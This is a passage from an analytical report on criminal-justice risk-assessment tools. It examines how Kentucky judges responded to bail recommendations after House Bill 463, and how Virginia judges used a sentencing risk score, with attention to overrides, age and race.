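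The baseline also mixes two sets of bail rules, because the four years before July 2013 include two years before House Bill 463 and two years after it. Even with complete data, the difference between the 10% baseline and the later rate would not have isolated the effect of the new tool.

The unfinished cases are less of a problem for the foundation's evidence that the tool could rank people by risk. The share of released people who missed court rose steadily from 6% at a score of 1 to 30% at a score of 6, and the share rearrested rose from 3% to 23%. A separate flag for violence, which only a small group of judges saw during those months, marked 6% of released defendants. Of these, 8.6% were arrested for a new violent offence, 17 times the rate among the rest. The unfinished cases would have changed these percentages somewhat but are unlikely to have reversed the ranking. The tool could therefore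 predict risk, but this does not show that judges made better decisions with it.

### Why the effect was small and faded

Kentucky's older tool also ranked people by risk, which makes a bad tool a less likely explanation for the disappointing result. In The Advocate's figures for 2010, 94% of released low-risk defendants came to court, compared with 89% at moderate risk and 85% at high risk. The differences were modest and most high-risk defendants came to court, so a judge could reasonably treat the rating as one piece of information among several. These figures, like New York's, leave out everyone whom judges kept in jail.

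In the first months, non-financial release jumped for exactly the groups the law targeted, which suggests that judges as a whole were not simply ignoring the score, though some may have been. Stevenson and Doleac found that some judges granted non-financial release to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge granted it to 37%, and so overrode the default about two-thirds of the time.

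Stevenson and Doleac calculate that if judges had followed the default every time, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. They start from a release rate of 63% for these two groups, but Stevenson's article gives 63% as the rate for all defendants. The Advocate's figures imply a starting rate of about 69%, in which case the increase would have been 31 points. The actual increase was 4 points, a small fraction of either estimate.

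Another possible reason is that judges learned little from the score. Stevenson cautions that Kentucky had the tool before the law, so her study doesn't measure the effect of introducing one. It measures the effect of making an available score mandatory and attaching a default to it, along with the rest of the law. In 2010, judges were already releasing low-risk people much more often than high-risk people. The change might be larger in a state where judges had never seen a score. But what judges already knew can't explain why the effect faded, because they had as much information in 2015 as in 2011. If they already knew who was low risk, the many overrides suggest they disagreed about what to do with those people, or cared about something the score doesn't measure.

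Stevenson and Doleac point to judges' incentives. Kentucky's Circuit Court judges, who hear felony cases, run for election every eight years. Voters may punish a judge if someone she releases commits a crime, but they are unlikely to notice when a harmless person stays in jail. In principle, a judge could defend a release that goes wrong by citing the defendant's low risk score. Stevenson and Doleac contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. But that reform also changed much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of electing judges rather than appointing them.

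Elections could explain why Kentucky judges were cautious overall. They are less useful for explaining why one judge granted non-financial release to most low- and moderate-risk defendants while another almost never did, since both faced voters. They also don't explain the timing, because judges were already elected when they changed their practice in 2011. Perhaps the new law protected judges from political criticism at first, but less so as public attention moved on. Or perhaps a few releases that ended badly made them more careful. Both explanations fit the time trend equally well.

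It is also possible that judges were right to pull back. After the law took effect, more defendants missed court and more were rearrested, and judges would have seen some of those cases themselves. A judge who had released several people because they were rated low risk, and then had to issue warrants for them, might decide that cash bail had been useful. In statewide figures, this would look the same as a judge slipping back into old habits. Stevenson describes the change as a return to habits, but her results don't show whether judges had good reasons for it.

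Her study doesn't measure whether any individual override was right. Suppose the tool rates a man as low risk, but the judge sets bail at $500 because the man is accused of threatening a neighbour. The study counts this as an override whatever happens next. If he can't pay, he stays in jail, and nobody learns whether he would have come to court or left the neighbour alone. If he pays and comes to every hearing, the judge may have been wrong to doubt him, or he may have come because he wanted his $500 back.

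## Kentucky reanalysed: whom judges overrode, and what a recommendation adds to a score

Stevenson's statewide figures don't show whose recommendations Kentucky judges overrode, or how much of the change came from the default alone. Albright has since used the same 2011 law to study both questions.

### Which judges, and which defendants

Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, compared bail decisions for Black and white defendants with the same risk rating. The racial gap in non-financial release grew after the law, for two reasons. Judges who heard more cases with Black defendants changed their practice less than other judges. The same judge was also more likely to override the default for a Black defendant rated moderate risk than for a similar white defendant.

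The first reason appears to matter more. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, traced the smaller gain for Black defendants mainly to differences between judges.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two judges each hear 100 defendants rated low or moderate risk. Judge A's defendants are 90 white and 10 Black, and Judge B's are 50 white and 50 Black. Before the law takes effect, both judges grant non-financial release to 30% of each racial group. Afterward, Judge A grants it to 60% of each group, while Judge B stays at 30%. Across the two courtrooms, 69 of 140 white defendants (49%) now get non-financial release, compared with 21 of 60 Black defendants (35%). This creates a 14-point gap, even though each judge releases white and Black defendants at the same rate.

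This is how Stevenson could find no change in racial gaps once she removed each county's own trend. Doing so amounts to comparing Black and white defendants in the same place, and in the example the gap within each courtroom is still zero. A court system that checked the two judges separately would find no racial gap in either one's decisions.

The second pattern is harder to reconcile with Stevenson's result, because a judge who overrides more often for Black defendants creates a gap within her own county. But she may have had the same gap before the law. For example, she might have granted non-financial release to 40% of white and 30% of Black defendants at moderate risk before the law, and to 60% and 50% now. The gap would be 10 points in both periods, even though she now overrides 40% of the recommendations for white defendants and 50% of those for Black defendants. If the gap at moderate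 risk did widen, the change may have been too small to detect among all defendants, most of whom had a different rating or none.

A difference in overrides doesn't prove prejudice, but it can't come from how a defendant behaves in court, because Kentucky judges usually set bail by phone without the defendant present. One possible explanation, which The Intercept raised in 2020, is that judges read the label "moderate risk" differently depending on the defendant's race.

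To explain the differences between judges, Albright suggests that a recommendation may give a judge less political cover in a racially mixed county. This is a guess made after seeing the result, and such counties differ from whiter ones in many other ways.

### Same score, new recommendation

The idea of political cover comes from the main part of Albright's paper, which examines what a recommendation adds when the judge already knows the score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), the latest full version, no longer covers race in its main text and gives a lower estimate of the recommendation's effect than the 2024 version.

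Kentucky used the same checklist from March 2011 to the end of June 2013. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces its 12 questions, which were worth up to 24 points. Reed, the invented shoplifting defendant, would have received 7 points for his pending case, 2 for his old conviction (if it was a misdemeanour), 2 for the missed court date and 2 for having no verified local address. His total of 13 would have been the highest score that counted as moderate risk. If the officer had also been unable to verify that Reed could support himself, Reed would have scored 14 and been high risk. The judge heard only the risk level.

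Before June 8, 2011, scores of 13 and 14 differed only in that label. Afterwards, a score of 13 also came with a recommendation of non-financial release, while a 14 came with none.

About 90% of cases scored below 14, but judges had been granting non-financial release in only 32% of cases. A cutoff that matched that rate would have covered only scores below 4.

Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions that district judges made while the checklist stayed the same. The law had also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, so Albright excluded the affected offences. This addresses one of the main concerns about Stevenson's before-and-after comparison, that the mix of arrested people had changed.

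The first analysis compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation. Non-financial release in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, from a rate of 31%, an increase of about half. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. It was 14.8 points at a score of 0, where judges had previously granted non-financial release to 60% of people, and 10.1 points at a score of 13, where they had granted it to 18%.

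This estimate also includes the effects of any other part of the law that affected low- and moderate-risk defendants differently from high-risk ones. For example, the limit on cash bail for misdemeanours may have mattered more for people with low scores.

The second comparison avoids much of this problem by looking only at people near the cutoff. Albright measured the gap at the cutoff before and after the law and subtracted the earlier gap from the later one, a method called differences-in-discontinuities. An ordinary regression discontinuity wouldn't be enough, because the label also changes at 14, and the share of people with an earlier felony conviction jumps from about 40% to 60%. Both differences existed before the law, so subtracting the earlier gap should remove their effect.

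| Gap in non-financial release at the cutoff | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The first row suggests that the recommendation added 6.2 points to a rate of 16%, an increase of about 40%. But the rating was optional before the law, so some judges may not have heard it then. For them, the label and the recommendation arrived together, so part of the 6.2 points could be due to the label.

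Albright uses the second row to estimate how often that happened. People on both sides of the line between low and moderate risk get the same recommendation, so the gap there should reflect the label. The gap was 7.9 points before judges had to consider the rating and 9.9 points once they all had to. Dividing 7.9 by 9.9 gives 0.80, so Albright infers that judges were already using the rating in about 80% of cases.

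In the other 20%, the label was new. If L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", the recommendation's effect is 6.2 − 0.2L points. Albright assumes that a worse label or a felony record never makes judges more lenient. Under that assumption, L is at least zero, and it is at most 8.1 points because 0.8L cannot exceed the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

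The calculation also assumes that judges who hadn't used the rating would react to it the same way as those who had, and that judges used it equally often at both cutoffs. It treats the gaps in the table as exact, but they are imprecise because the period before the law lasted less than three months. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the stated range. In the 2024 version, Albright had put the effect near the cutoff at 50%.

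A simpler check, which doesn't depend on the 80% figure, is to look at people charged with a misdemeanour who scored 0, meaning they had none of the risk factors on the checklist. They made up about 7% of cases. A judge doesn't need a rating to see that these people are low risk, yet their rate of non-financial release still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Together, these results are good evidence that the recommendation itself changed decisions. Near the cutoff, it accounts for roughly three-quarters or more of the increase. Kleinberg and colleagues had simulated the gains from ranking New York defendants better, but in Kentucky judges changed their decisions even though the ranking stayed the same. Albright measured the kind of bail judges set, not whether defendants left jail or came to court, so the results don't show that the new decisions were better.

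Albright cites similar findings. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that mistakes in calculating the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines affected the sentences people received. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their risk tool stopped recommending release, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

### Who takes the blame

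Albright's explanation is that even if judges mostly knew the risk already, the recommendation mattered because it shifted some of the blame for a mistake from the judge to the legislature. Judges risk more blame for a release that goes wrong than for needless detention.

In Albright's model, the judge compares the expected downsides of two options. For cash bail, the downside is the chance that it keeps the defendant in jail, multiplied by how bad jailing the person would be for the judge. For non-financial release, it is the chance of a missed court date or new arrest, multiplied by how bad that would be for the judge. The judge picks the option with the smaller expected downside.

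Suppose, using invented numbers, that cash bail has a 50% chance of keeping a man in jail, and that the judge counts his detention as a loss of 2 units. The expected loss from cash bail is 1. She thinks there is a 15% chance that he will miss court or be rearrested if she releases him, which she counts as a loss of 10. The expected loss from release is 1.5, so she sets cash bail. Then the legislature recommends release for people like him. If he does miss court or is rearrested, she can now say that she followed the law, which reduces the loss to 6. The expected loss from release falls to 0.9, so she releases him, even though she still estimates his risk at 15%.

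Non-financial release increased at low and moderate risk but did not change at high risk, as would be expected if the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced. If it had only conveyed information, it should have had little effect, because the judges already had that information.

But other explanations predict the same thing. Under the law, courts "shall" release these defendants, and some judges may have just obeyed it. Others may have taken the cutoff as a sign of how much risk the public would accept. Agreeing was also slightly easier, since a judge who overrode the default had to give a reason, though "flight risk" over the phone was enough.

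Albright's direct evidence on blame is anecdotal. In New York City, judges told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. The April 2025 abstract mentions liability, but in the more cautious abstract now on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright writes only that the results are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions".

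If judges follow recommendations for political cover against blame, a judge who faces voters next year should respond more strongly than one who has just won another term. An equal response from both would count against this explanation, as would a survey in which voters blamed a judge just as much for a release that followed a recommendation as for one that went against it. A court could also keep the recommendation but stop asking judges to explain overrides. If compliance then collapsed, judges had probably been following recommendations mainly to avoid the small trouble of giving a reason.

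The gradual return to cash bail is also hard to explain by blame, because the recommendation was still in the law. Albright's data end in June 2013 and miss much of that return. If blame explains both the jump and the return, the recommendation must have protected judges from blame less as time passed.

### What judges say about it

Researchers have also asked judges why they follow or override risk tools. The judges' answers don't measure what affected their decisions, because a judge may not know what swayed her in a five-minute hearing, or may give a more respectable reason.

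In *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele and co-authors describe bail decisions as a mix of quick intuition and slower deliberation, made quickly and with little information. "Override" in their title means careful reasoning correcting a first impression, not a judge departing from a tool's recommendation. They attribute judges' intuitions to years of education and experience but warn that intuition can also produce systematic errors. A judge who forms her view intuitively before considering the score may think that a recommendation that disagrees with her needs explaining, rather than her own view.

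Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) notes that in earlier interview studies court officials had mixed opinions of risk scores, and some used them in hearings more than others. Esthappan asked judges how they used the scores. According to Techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), a news report on the study, some valued the score as one more fact in a hearing that often lasted less than five minutes. Reputation also mattered a great deal. Judges often deferred to the score when they thought a charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with public safety, because a mistake in such a case would do them little harm.

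This supports Albright's view that judges think about blame, but it doesn't neatly fit the idea that recommendations protect them from it. That protection should be most useful when there is a lot of blame to avoid, but these judges described deferring when there was little. Perhaps a recommendation is enough protection in a shoplifting case but not in one that could make the evening news, so judges follow the tool for minor charges and override it for serious ones.

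### Release without a judge

For some minor charges, Kentucky's Supreme Court stopped relying on judges to follow recommendations. In September 2013 it began a pilot programme in a few counties under which pretrial officers release eligible people without calling a judge. These people pay no bail, even if they later miss court, though missing court can still lead to a warrant or a fine. The programme became mandatory statewide in January 2017.

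Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, describes the three conditions a case must meet. It must start with an ordinary arrest rather than, for example, a warrant for missing court. Every charge must be on a list of nonviolent, non-sexual misdemeanours, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct or driving without insurance. The person must also score below 8 on a 2-to-12 scale that Kentucky derives from the Public Safety Assessment. About 21% of cases meet all three conditions.

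Albright evaluated the programme in 99 counties by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants in the same county, before and after the programme began. Before it began, judges released 19.8% of eligible defendants on recognizance. The programme raised that rate by 50.5 percentage points. Much of the increase came from people who would otherwise have had an unsecured bond, but the share given cash bail also fell by 20.6 points, from 32.9%.

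The 2011 recommendation had a smaller effect on a roughly similar group. Among people charged with a misdemeanour who scored 0, it reduced the use of cash bail or outright detention by about 15 percentage points, from 34%. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ and the programme was added to an existing recommendation. The estimate of 20.6 points for the programme may also be too low, because court records don't identify perfectly who was eligible.

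Before the programme, 76% of eligible people were released within a day, and the programme raised this by 13.7 percentage points. Together, they spent 223,000 fewer hours in jail each year, a fall of a little over 40%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. For each additional missed court date, the group as a whole spent 26 fewer days in jail.

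Some counties had relied mainly on cash bail for minor charges and others on unsecured bonds, and Albright used this difference to estimate the effect of replacing each with automatic release. Replacing unsecured bonds got people out faster and hardly changed their behaviour, which suggests that the threat of owing money later did little to bring them to court. When automatic release replaced cash bail, 47% of people got out within a day who otherwise would not have. But 12% of those who would have come to court missed a date, and 4.6% of those who would have avoided rearrest were rearrested, though whether the increase in rearrests is statistically significant depends on the method. For each additional rearrest, ten people avoided a longer stay in jail.

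An automatic rule also prevents the overrides that would have been right. For this group the loss seems to have been modest, at least as measured by rearrests. That is weak evidence about violent charges, which the programme leaves to judges.

The programme was still running in 2026, as the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol. The state's Supreme Court issued amended orders authorising it in 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Kentucky Court of Justice, *Administrative Orders*). *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) explains that staff first check whether a person qualifies and call a judge only if the person does not. The judge then receives the police citation, the person's criminal history and a report that still contains the risk scores and a recommendation.

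## Virginia: judges used the score but spared the young

Virginia judges see a risk score at sentencing, whereas Kentucky judges saw one when deciding whether to jail someone before trial. At sentencing, judges must also decide how much punishment a person deserves, and a score that predicts new crimes can conflict with that judgement. In Virginia, the conflict was clearest for young defendants.

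In 1994 Virginia lawmakers abolished parole, lengthened sentences for violent crimes and required people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85% of their terms. To free up prison beds, they also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders. Diversion means probation or another lighter sanction instead of the jail or prison term that the state's sentencing guidelines recommend. If the guidelines recommend prison, a shorter stay in a local jail also counts.

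### Virginia's two tools

The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, a state agency, built the tool from the records of about 1,500 people convicted of property and drug felonies. The commission looked for facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years. Six judicial circuits tried an early version from the late 1990s, and the National Center for State Courts estimated that the pilot produced a net benefit of $1.5 million. Most of the savings came from 555 people whom judges diverted from incarceration. Those savings are real only if these people would have been incarcerated without the tool, but judges elsewhere in the state diverted about a third of eligible people before they had it.

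Virginia began using a revised tool statewide on July 1, 2002. It covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who have no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison. The points below come from the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's slides, *Integration of Offender Recidivism Risk Assessment into Virginia Sentencing* (2008). The two men are invented, and both have committed larceny and lack regular work.

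| Fact | Possible points | Man aged 22, no record | Man aged 47, jailed twice before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 3 for drugs or fraud, 11 for larceny | 11 | 11 |
| Male | 0 or 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Age at the offence | 13 if under 30, 8 if 30 to 40, 1 if 41 to 46, 0 if older | 13 | 0 |
| No regular work | 0 or 9 | 9 | 9 |
| At least 26 and never married | 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Additional offence | 0 or 5 | 0 | 0 |
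| Arrest or confinement in the past 18 months | 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier felonies | 3 as an adult, 6 as a juvenile, 9 for both | 0 | 3 |
| Past adult incarcerations | 3 for one or two, 6 for three or four, 9 for five or more | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 41 | 34 |

A score of 35 or less led to a recommendation for diversion, so the older man would be recommended for it and the younger man would not. Even if the older man had been incarcerated five times, he would score only 40.

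The commission chose the cutoff so that 25% of prison-bound people would qualify. In its 2001 study, 12% of people below the cutoff had a new felony conviction within three years, compared with 38% of those above it. In July 2004 it raised the cutoff to a score of 38, after calculating that the reconviction rate in the recommended group would rise only from 12.4% to 13.6%. The share of assessed people who got the recommendation rose from 36% in 2003 to 49% in 2006.

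The judge sees a ticked box on the cover sheet and can find the exact score on a later page. She can ignore a recommendation to divert without explaining why, because the state counts both the ordinary sentence and the diversion as complying with the guidelines. For 2006 the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission reported 85% compliance in these cases. But the tool recommended diversion in 49% of all the cases, and judges followed that recommendation in 21% of all the cases, so they diverted only about 42% of the people recommended for it. The legislature, which reappoints judges every eight years, has formally considered guideline compliance since 2009, but a judge could do well on that measure without ever diverting anyone.

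The tool for sex offenders, which started a year earlier, can only make the guidelines harsher. For one rape case in the commission's slides, the suggested range runs from 6 years and 8 months to 14 years and 5 months. A score of 28 to 33 raises the top of the range by 50%, to 21 years and 8 months. A score of 34 to 43 doubles the top, and 44 or more quadruples it to 57 years and 8 months. The bottom of the range stays the same, and so does the whole range for anyone who scores under 28.

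### What happened at the cutoff

In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below and just above the diversion cutoff in the tool's first two years. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. In the online appendix to the 2024 article, the difference in sentence length is about 1.75 months, and the sample's average sentence is just under 11 months.

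Prosecutors and probation officers probably didn't manipulate the scores on a large scale. People on either side of the cutoff did not differ noticeably in age, race, gender, offence or suggested sentence. Bunching below the cutoff is hard to spot, though, because so many items are worth a multiple of three that scores cluster at certain values even without manipulation.

The score also appears to have affected sentences far from the cutoff. There were no scores from before 2002, so Stevenson and Doleac predicted them from age, offence and criminal record. In the 2019 paper, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. In the 2024 appendix, the link between predicted risk and sentence length became roughly 25% to 30% stronger after Virginia introduced the tool.

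Judges used the score but often overrode it. According to the 2019 paper, they diverted 44% of the people recommended for diversion and 16% of the others. Most of this 28-point gap would probably have existed without the tool, since people with low scores tend to have shorter records. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported in their policy brief that the strictest judges diverted about 20% of the low-risk group and the most lenient almost 70%.

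The sentences attributed to judges here partly reflect plea deals. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and many of those pleas included an agreement on the sentence. Staff completed a risk form in only about 70% of the cases that looked eligible, and were less likely to complete one when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence.

### Why the total stayed the same

Stevenson and Doleac used difference-in-differences to test whether the tool reduced incarceration overall. Their comparison group was people whose offence or record made them ineligible for the tool.

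Stevenson and Doleac found no net effect on incarceration or sentence length. In their 2024 appendix, which covers about 65,000 cases, incarceration rose by 1 percentage point and sentence length by about 4%, but neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. The raw diversion rate went from 34% to 33%, according to the 2018 brief, although full compliance could have raised it by up to a quarter.

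Both results can be true if judges became more lenient below the cutoff and harsher above it. Here is an invented group of 1,000 defendants, with a gap at the cutoff close to the real gap.

| Group | Incarcerated without the tool | Incarcerated with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 400 people below the cutoff | 300 (75%) | 286 (71.5%) |
| 600 people above the cutoff | 510 (85%) | 524 (87.3%) |
| All 1,000 | 810 | 810 |

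Fourteen people below the cutoff avoid incarceration because they receive the recommendation, and 14 above it are incarcerated because they don't. These shifts widen the gap between the groups by about 6 points but don't change the total number of people incarcerated.

Lawmakers had not asked for stricter sentencing, and the guidelines for people above the cutoff were the same as before 2002. But whoever filled in the worksheet had to tick "Do NOT Recommend for Alternative Punishment" for a high score, and a judge could easily take that as advice to be strict. If Virginia had left the cover sheet blank for these people, judges might have kept diverting them at the old rate.

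There is no good evidence that the swap prevented crime. It should have prevented some, even with the same number of people behind bars, because the people now in jail are riskier than those now out. The 2019 paper reported a small, statistically significant rise of about 1 point in new felony convictions within three years. In the 2024 appendix, the corresponding estimate is 0.8 points and no longer significant. A few of the appendix's other tests still show a significant rise, and none shows a significant fall.

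This is stronger evidence against a large gain than against a small one. If, in the invented example, the 14 extra people jailed would have been reconvicted at a rate of 38% and the 14 spared at 12%, the swap would prevent about four reconvictions per 1,000 defendants. The margin of error in the 2024 estimate is about 11 per 1,000 either way, so the study could not have detected an improvement that small. It could have detected a cut of a quarter in reconvictions, similar to the cut in missed court dates that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for New York.

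### Leniency toward defendants under 23

Judges' overrides favored young defendants, women and people without regular work. In the 2024 appendix, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who had the same risk score, suggested sentence and judge. Those under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants. Women's sentences were about 12% shorter than men's, and people without regular work got sentences about 7% shorter than people with it. Being young can add as many as 13 points to the risk score and being out of work adds 9, so both make a recommendation for diversion less likely, yet judges treated both as reasons for leniency. In the 2019 paper, young defendants on both sides of the cutoff were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older defendants with the same score and suggested sentence.

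Judges reduced the tool's harm to young defendants but didn't eliminate it. In the 2019 paper, young defendants' incarceration rate rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, after subtracting the corresponding change among people the tool didn't cover, and their sentences became about 12% longer in relative terms. Estimates of the incarceration increase in the 2024 appendix, which uses different years and comparison groups, are between 4 and 5 points.

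Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance to estimate how much judges had softened the score's effect on young defendants. In the 2019 version of the paper, the simulation assumed that everyone recommended for diversion avoided jail and prison, and that everyone else got the typical sentence for their score and guidelines. The incarceration rate of defendants under 23 then rose by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, almost four times the actual increase. Their relative sentence length rose by about 45% according to the paper's results section, though its introduction gives 53%.

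The 15-point figure depends on what full compliance means, as four simulations in the 2024 appendix show.

| People recommended for diversion get | Everyone else gets | Change in incarceration, all eligible defendants | Change for under-23s relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison | Their actual sentence | −19 points | +12 points |
| 12 months in jail if the guidelines suggest prison, otherwise no jail | Their actual sentence | −7 points | +8 points |
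| No jail or prison | The average for their score and guidelines | −7 points | +16 points |
| 12 months in jail if the guidelines suggest prison, otherwise no jail | The average for their score and guidelines | +5 points | +11 points |

An average sentence is rarely zero, so giving everyone above the cutoff the average means incarcerating nearly all of them, including young people whom judges had spared. This policy is stricter than Virginia's law, which let judges be lenient above the cutoff.

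The last column is also easy to misread because it shows the effect on young defendants relative to older ones. About 27% of eligible defendants were under 23. By a rough calculation, the policy in the top row would cut incarceration by about 23 percentage points for older defendants and 10 for the young. Young defendants would benefit less, but fewer of them would go to jail than before. Under the policy in the third row, incarceration would fall by about 12 points for older defendants and rise by about 4 for the young. The abstract of Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 article describes this trade-off as less incarceration overall but longer sentences for youth.

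All four versions support the main finding. The age gap would have widened by 8 to 16 points if judges had strictly followed the score, but it widened by 4 or 5 points when they were free to override it.

### Blame or a mistake about risk

The tool can prevent less crime if judges won't jail young people for their high scores. Suppose a judge has one jail place for the two men in the worksheet example. Going by the scores, she would jail the 22-year-old, because people with his score are reconvicted more often. But she thinks a first offence at 22 deserves a second chance, so she jails the 47-year-old, whose predicted risk is lower. If she does this regularly, she can use the score only to choose among older defendants, and she gives up one of the best predictors on the worksheet, which is age.

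Whether the judge has made a mistake depends on her reasons. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, point out that youth lowers blame, because young people are less mature, but also raises the risk of new crimes. A judge who knows about both effects can weigh them against each other. But if she sees only a total of 41 points, she can't tell that 13 of them are for being young, so she may count the man's age against him without realising it.

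Stevenson and Doleac think Virginia judges spared young defendants mostly because they considered them less to blame. Leniency toward teenagers and young adults has a long history in American law. Every state has separate courts for juveniles, and when the 2019 paper appeared, Vermont was about to let those courts take people up to the age of 20. Judges who had worked in this tradition for decades are unlikely to have spared young people only because they underestimated their risk of reoffending.

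The sentencing data alone can't establish why judges were lenient with young defendants, because two different motives would produce the same sentences. If a 22-year-old and a 47-year-old have the same score, the older man must have 13 more points from his record or circumstances. A judge who gives the younger man a lighter sentence may be excusing his age, or she may believe, wrongly, that a long record predicts crime better than youth does.

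There is evidence against a third possibility, that judges could tell which young people were safer than their scores indicated. When Stevenson and Doleac accounted for a second risk score, built from more detailed records, the leniency toward the young hardly changed. Judges might still have noticed something that wasn't in any record. A researcher could test the blame explanation more directly by asking judges to predict reoffending and choose a sentence separately. If judges rated a 22-year-old as high risk and still chose probation, their leniency would be hard to attribute to a prediction error.

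### Other reasons why reoffending didn't fall

Sparing the young can explain only part of why crime did not fall, since young people went to jail somewhat more often than before. Jailing more high-scoring people may also have led to more crimes after their release, offsetting the crimes prevented while they were in jail.

Stevenson and Doleac tested this at the cutoff, where similar people received different sentences. In the 2019 paper, people just above the line, who were incarcerated more, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. If jail had caused more crime than it prevented, the longer follow-up should have shown it. The size of the effect is doubtful because these people were only 6 points more likely to be incarcerated, so longer terms would have to explain the rest. The result is also not significant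 for new convictions, and it is weak evidence about people with much higher scores. Still, the test does not support the idea that jail caused more crime on balance.

Weak prediction is a better explanation. The tool's AUC in the 2024 appendix is 0.579, not far above the 0.5 of a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac then built another tool using machine learning, many more inputs and race as a predictor. Even when they tested it on the same population they had used to build it, its AUC was only 0.591.

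A better formula would therefore have helped very little. The pretrial tools in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review scored higher, but they rank a more varied group. Virginia's tool ranks people who are already alike, because it excludes anyone with a violent record and anyone the guidelines wouldn't incarcerate. Still, among people who avoided incarceration, the 2019 paper found a reoffending rate about 14 percentage points higher in the riskiest tenth by score than in the safest tenth. But judges also see the criminal record, so they may have known much of this without the score.

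Judges seem to have lost interest in the score over time, as one would expect if the score gave them little information. The sentencing gap at the cutoff was largest in the first two years. It was smaller when Stevenson and Doleac moved the two-year window forward by one year, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of recommended people whom judges diverted also fell gradually, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. This decline is weaker evidence, because the higher cutoff of 2004 added riskier people to the recommended group. As in Kentucky, an evaluation of only the first two years would have overstated the tool's lasting influence.

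Reoffending did not fall even in the courts of the judges who responded most to the recommendation, the half with the largest gap at the cutoff. It should have fallen there if the tool failed mainly because judges ignored it. The age gap in those courts also grew by about as much as it did statewide, so these judges were still protecting young defendants.

### Mixed results on race

The worksheet doesn't include race, but Black defendants scored higher. Among defendants with the same suggested sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to fall below the cutoff, according to the 2019 paper. Past incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the gap in scores. Employment and marital status are hard to defend as reasons for punishment, and Virginia removed such items when it revised the tool in 2013.

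Judges' own decisions also produced a racial gap. In the 2024 appendix, Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others with the same score and suggested sentence, before the same judge. Versions of the study give different accounts of where judges' overrides varied by race. The 2019 paper found a significant difference only above the cutoff, where judges were about 3 points less likely to divert Black defendants. An abstract of another version, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes judges as more likely to follow recommendations for leniency when the defendant was white.

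Even so, neither the 2019 paper nor the 2024 appendix found that the tool widened the racial gap in sentencing statewide. A tool that gives Black defendants higher scores widens the gap only if following it would disadvantage them more than judges' own decisions did, and Virginia judges were already sentencing them more harshly. Age was different because judges on their own had been much more lenient with young defendants than sentencing by the score would have been. The statewide result is imprecise, however, and the 2019 paper could not rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences.

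The racial gap grew among the judges who responded most to the tool. Black defendants' sentences became about 17% longer relative to white defendants', and their incarceration rate rose by about 4 percentage points, though the second increase is only marginally significant. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but hesitate to generalise, since these judges may differ from others in ways the data don't show.

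The effect of full compliance on the racial gap is also uncertain. The 2019 simulation estimated that it would have increased Black defendants' relative incarceration by 3.7 points. Estimates in the 2024 appendix range from a 3-point increase to a 2-point decrease, depending on how compliance is defined.

### Whether courts had anywhere to send people

A judge may agree that a man is low risk but still send him to jail because the county has no drug treatment place for him. Garrett and Monahan (2020) examined this explanation in *Judging Risk*, using 2016 sentencing data and a survey of Virginia's Circuit Court judges, who hear felony cases.

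By 2016 the overall pattern had barely changed. Judges diverted 42% of people recommended for diversion and 23% of those with higher scores. Among people recommended for diversion, individual judges' rates ranged from 7% to 85%.

Of the 161 judges, 85 answered the survey. About eight in ten agreed that sentences for drug and property crimes should reflect the risk of new offences, but only about half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result. One judge wrote that he paid the worksheets little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Seven in ten said local alternatives to incarceration were less than adequate, and three-quarters said they would sentence differently if more were available. One judge described a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview.

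Judges can more easily blame a shortage of programmes than their own reluctance, so these answers need checking. Garrett and Monahan compared them with statewide data on mental health and drug treatment, and found that districts with more treatment available used substantially more sentences without jail.

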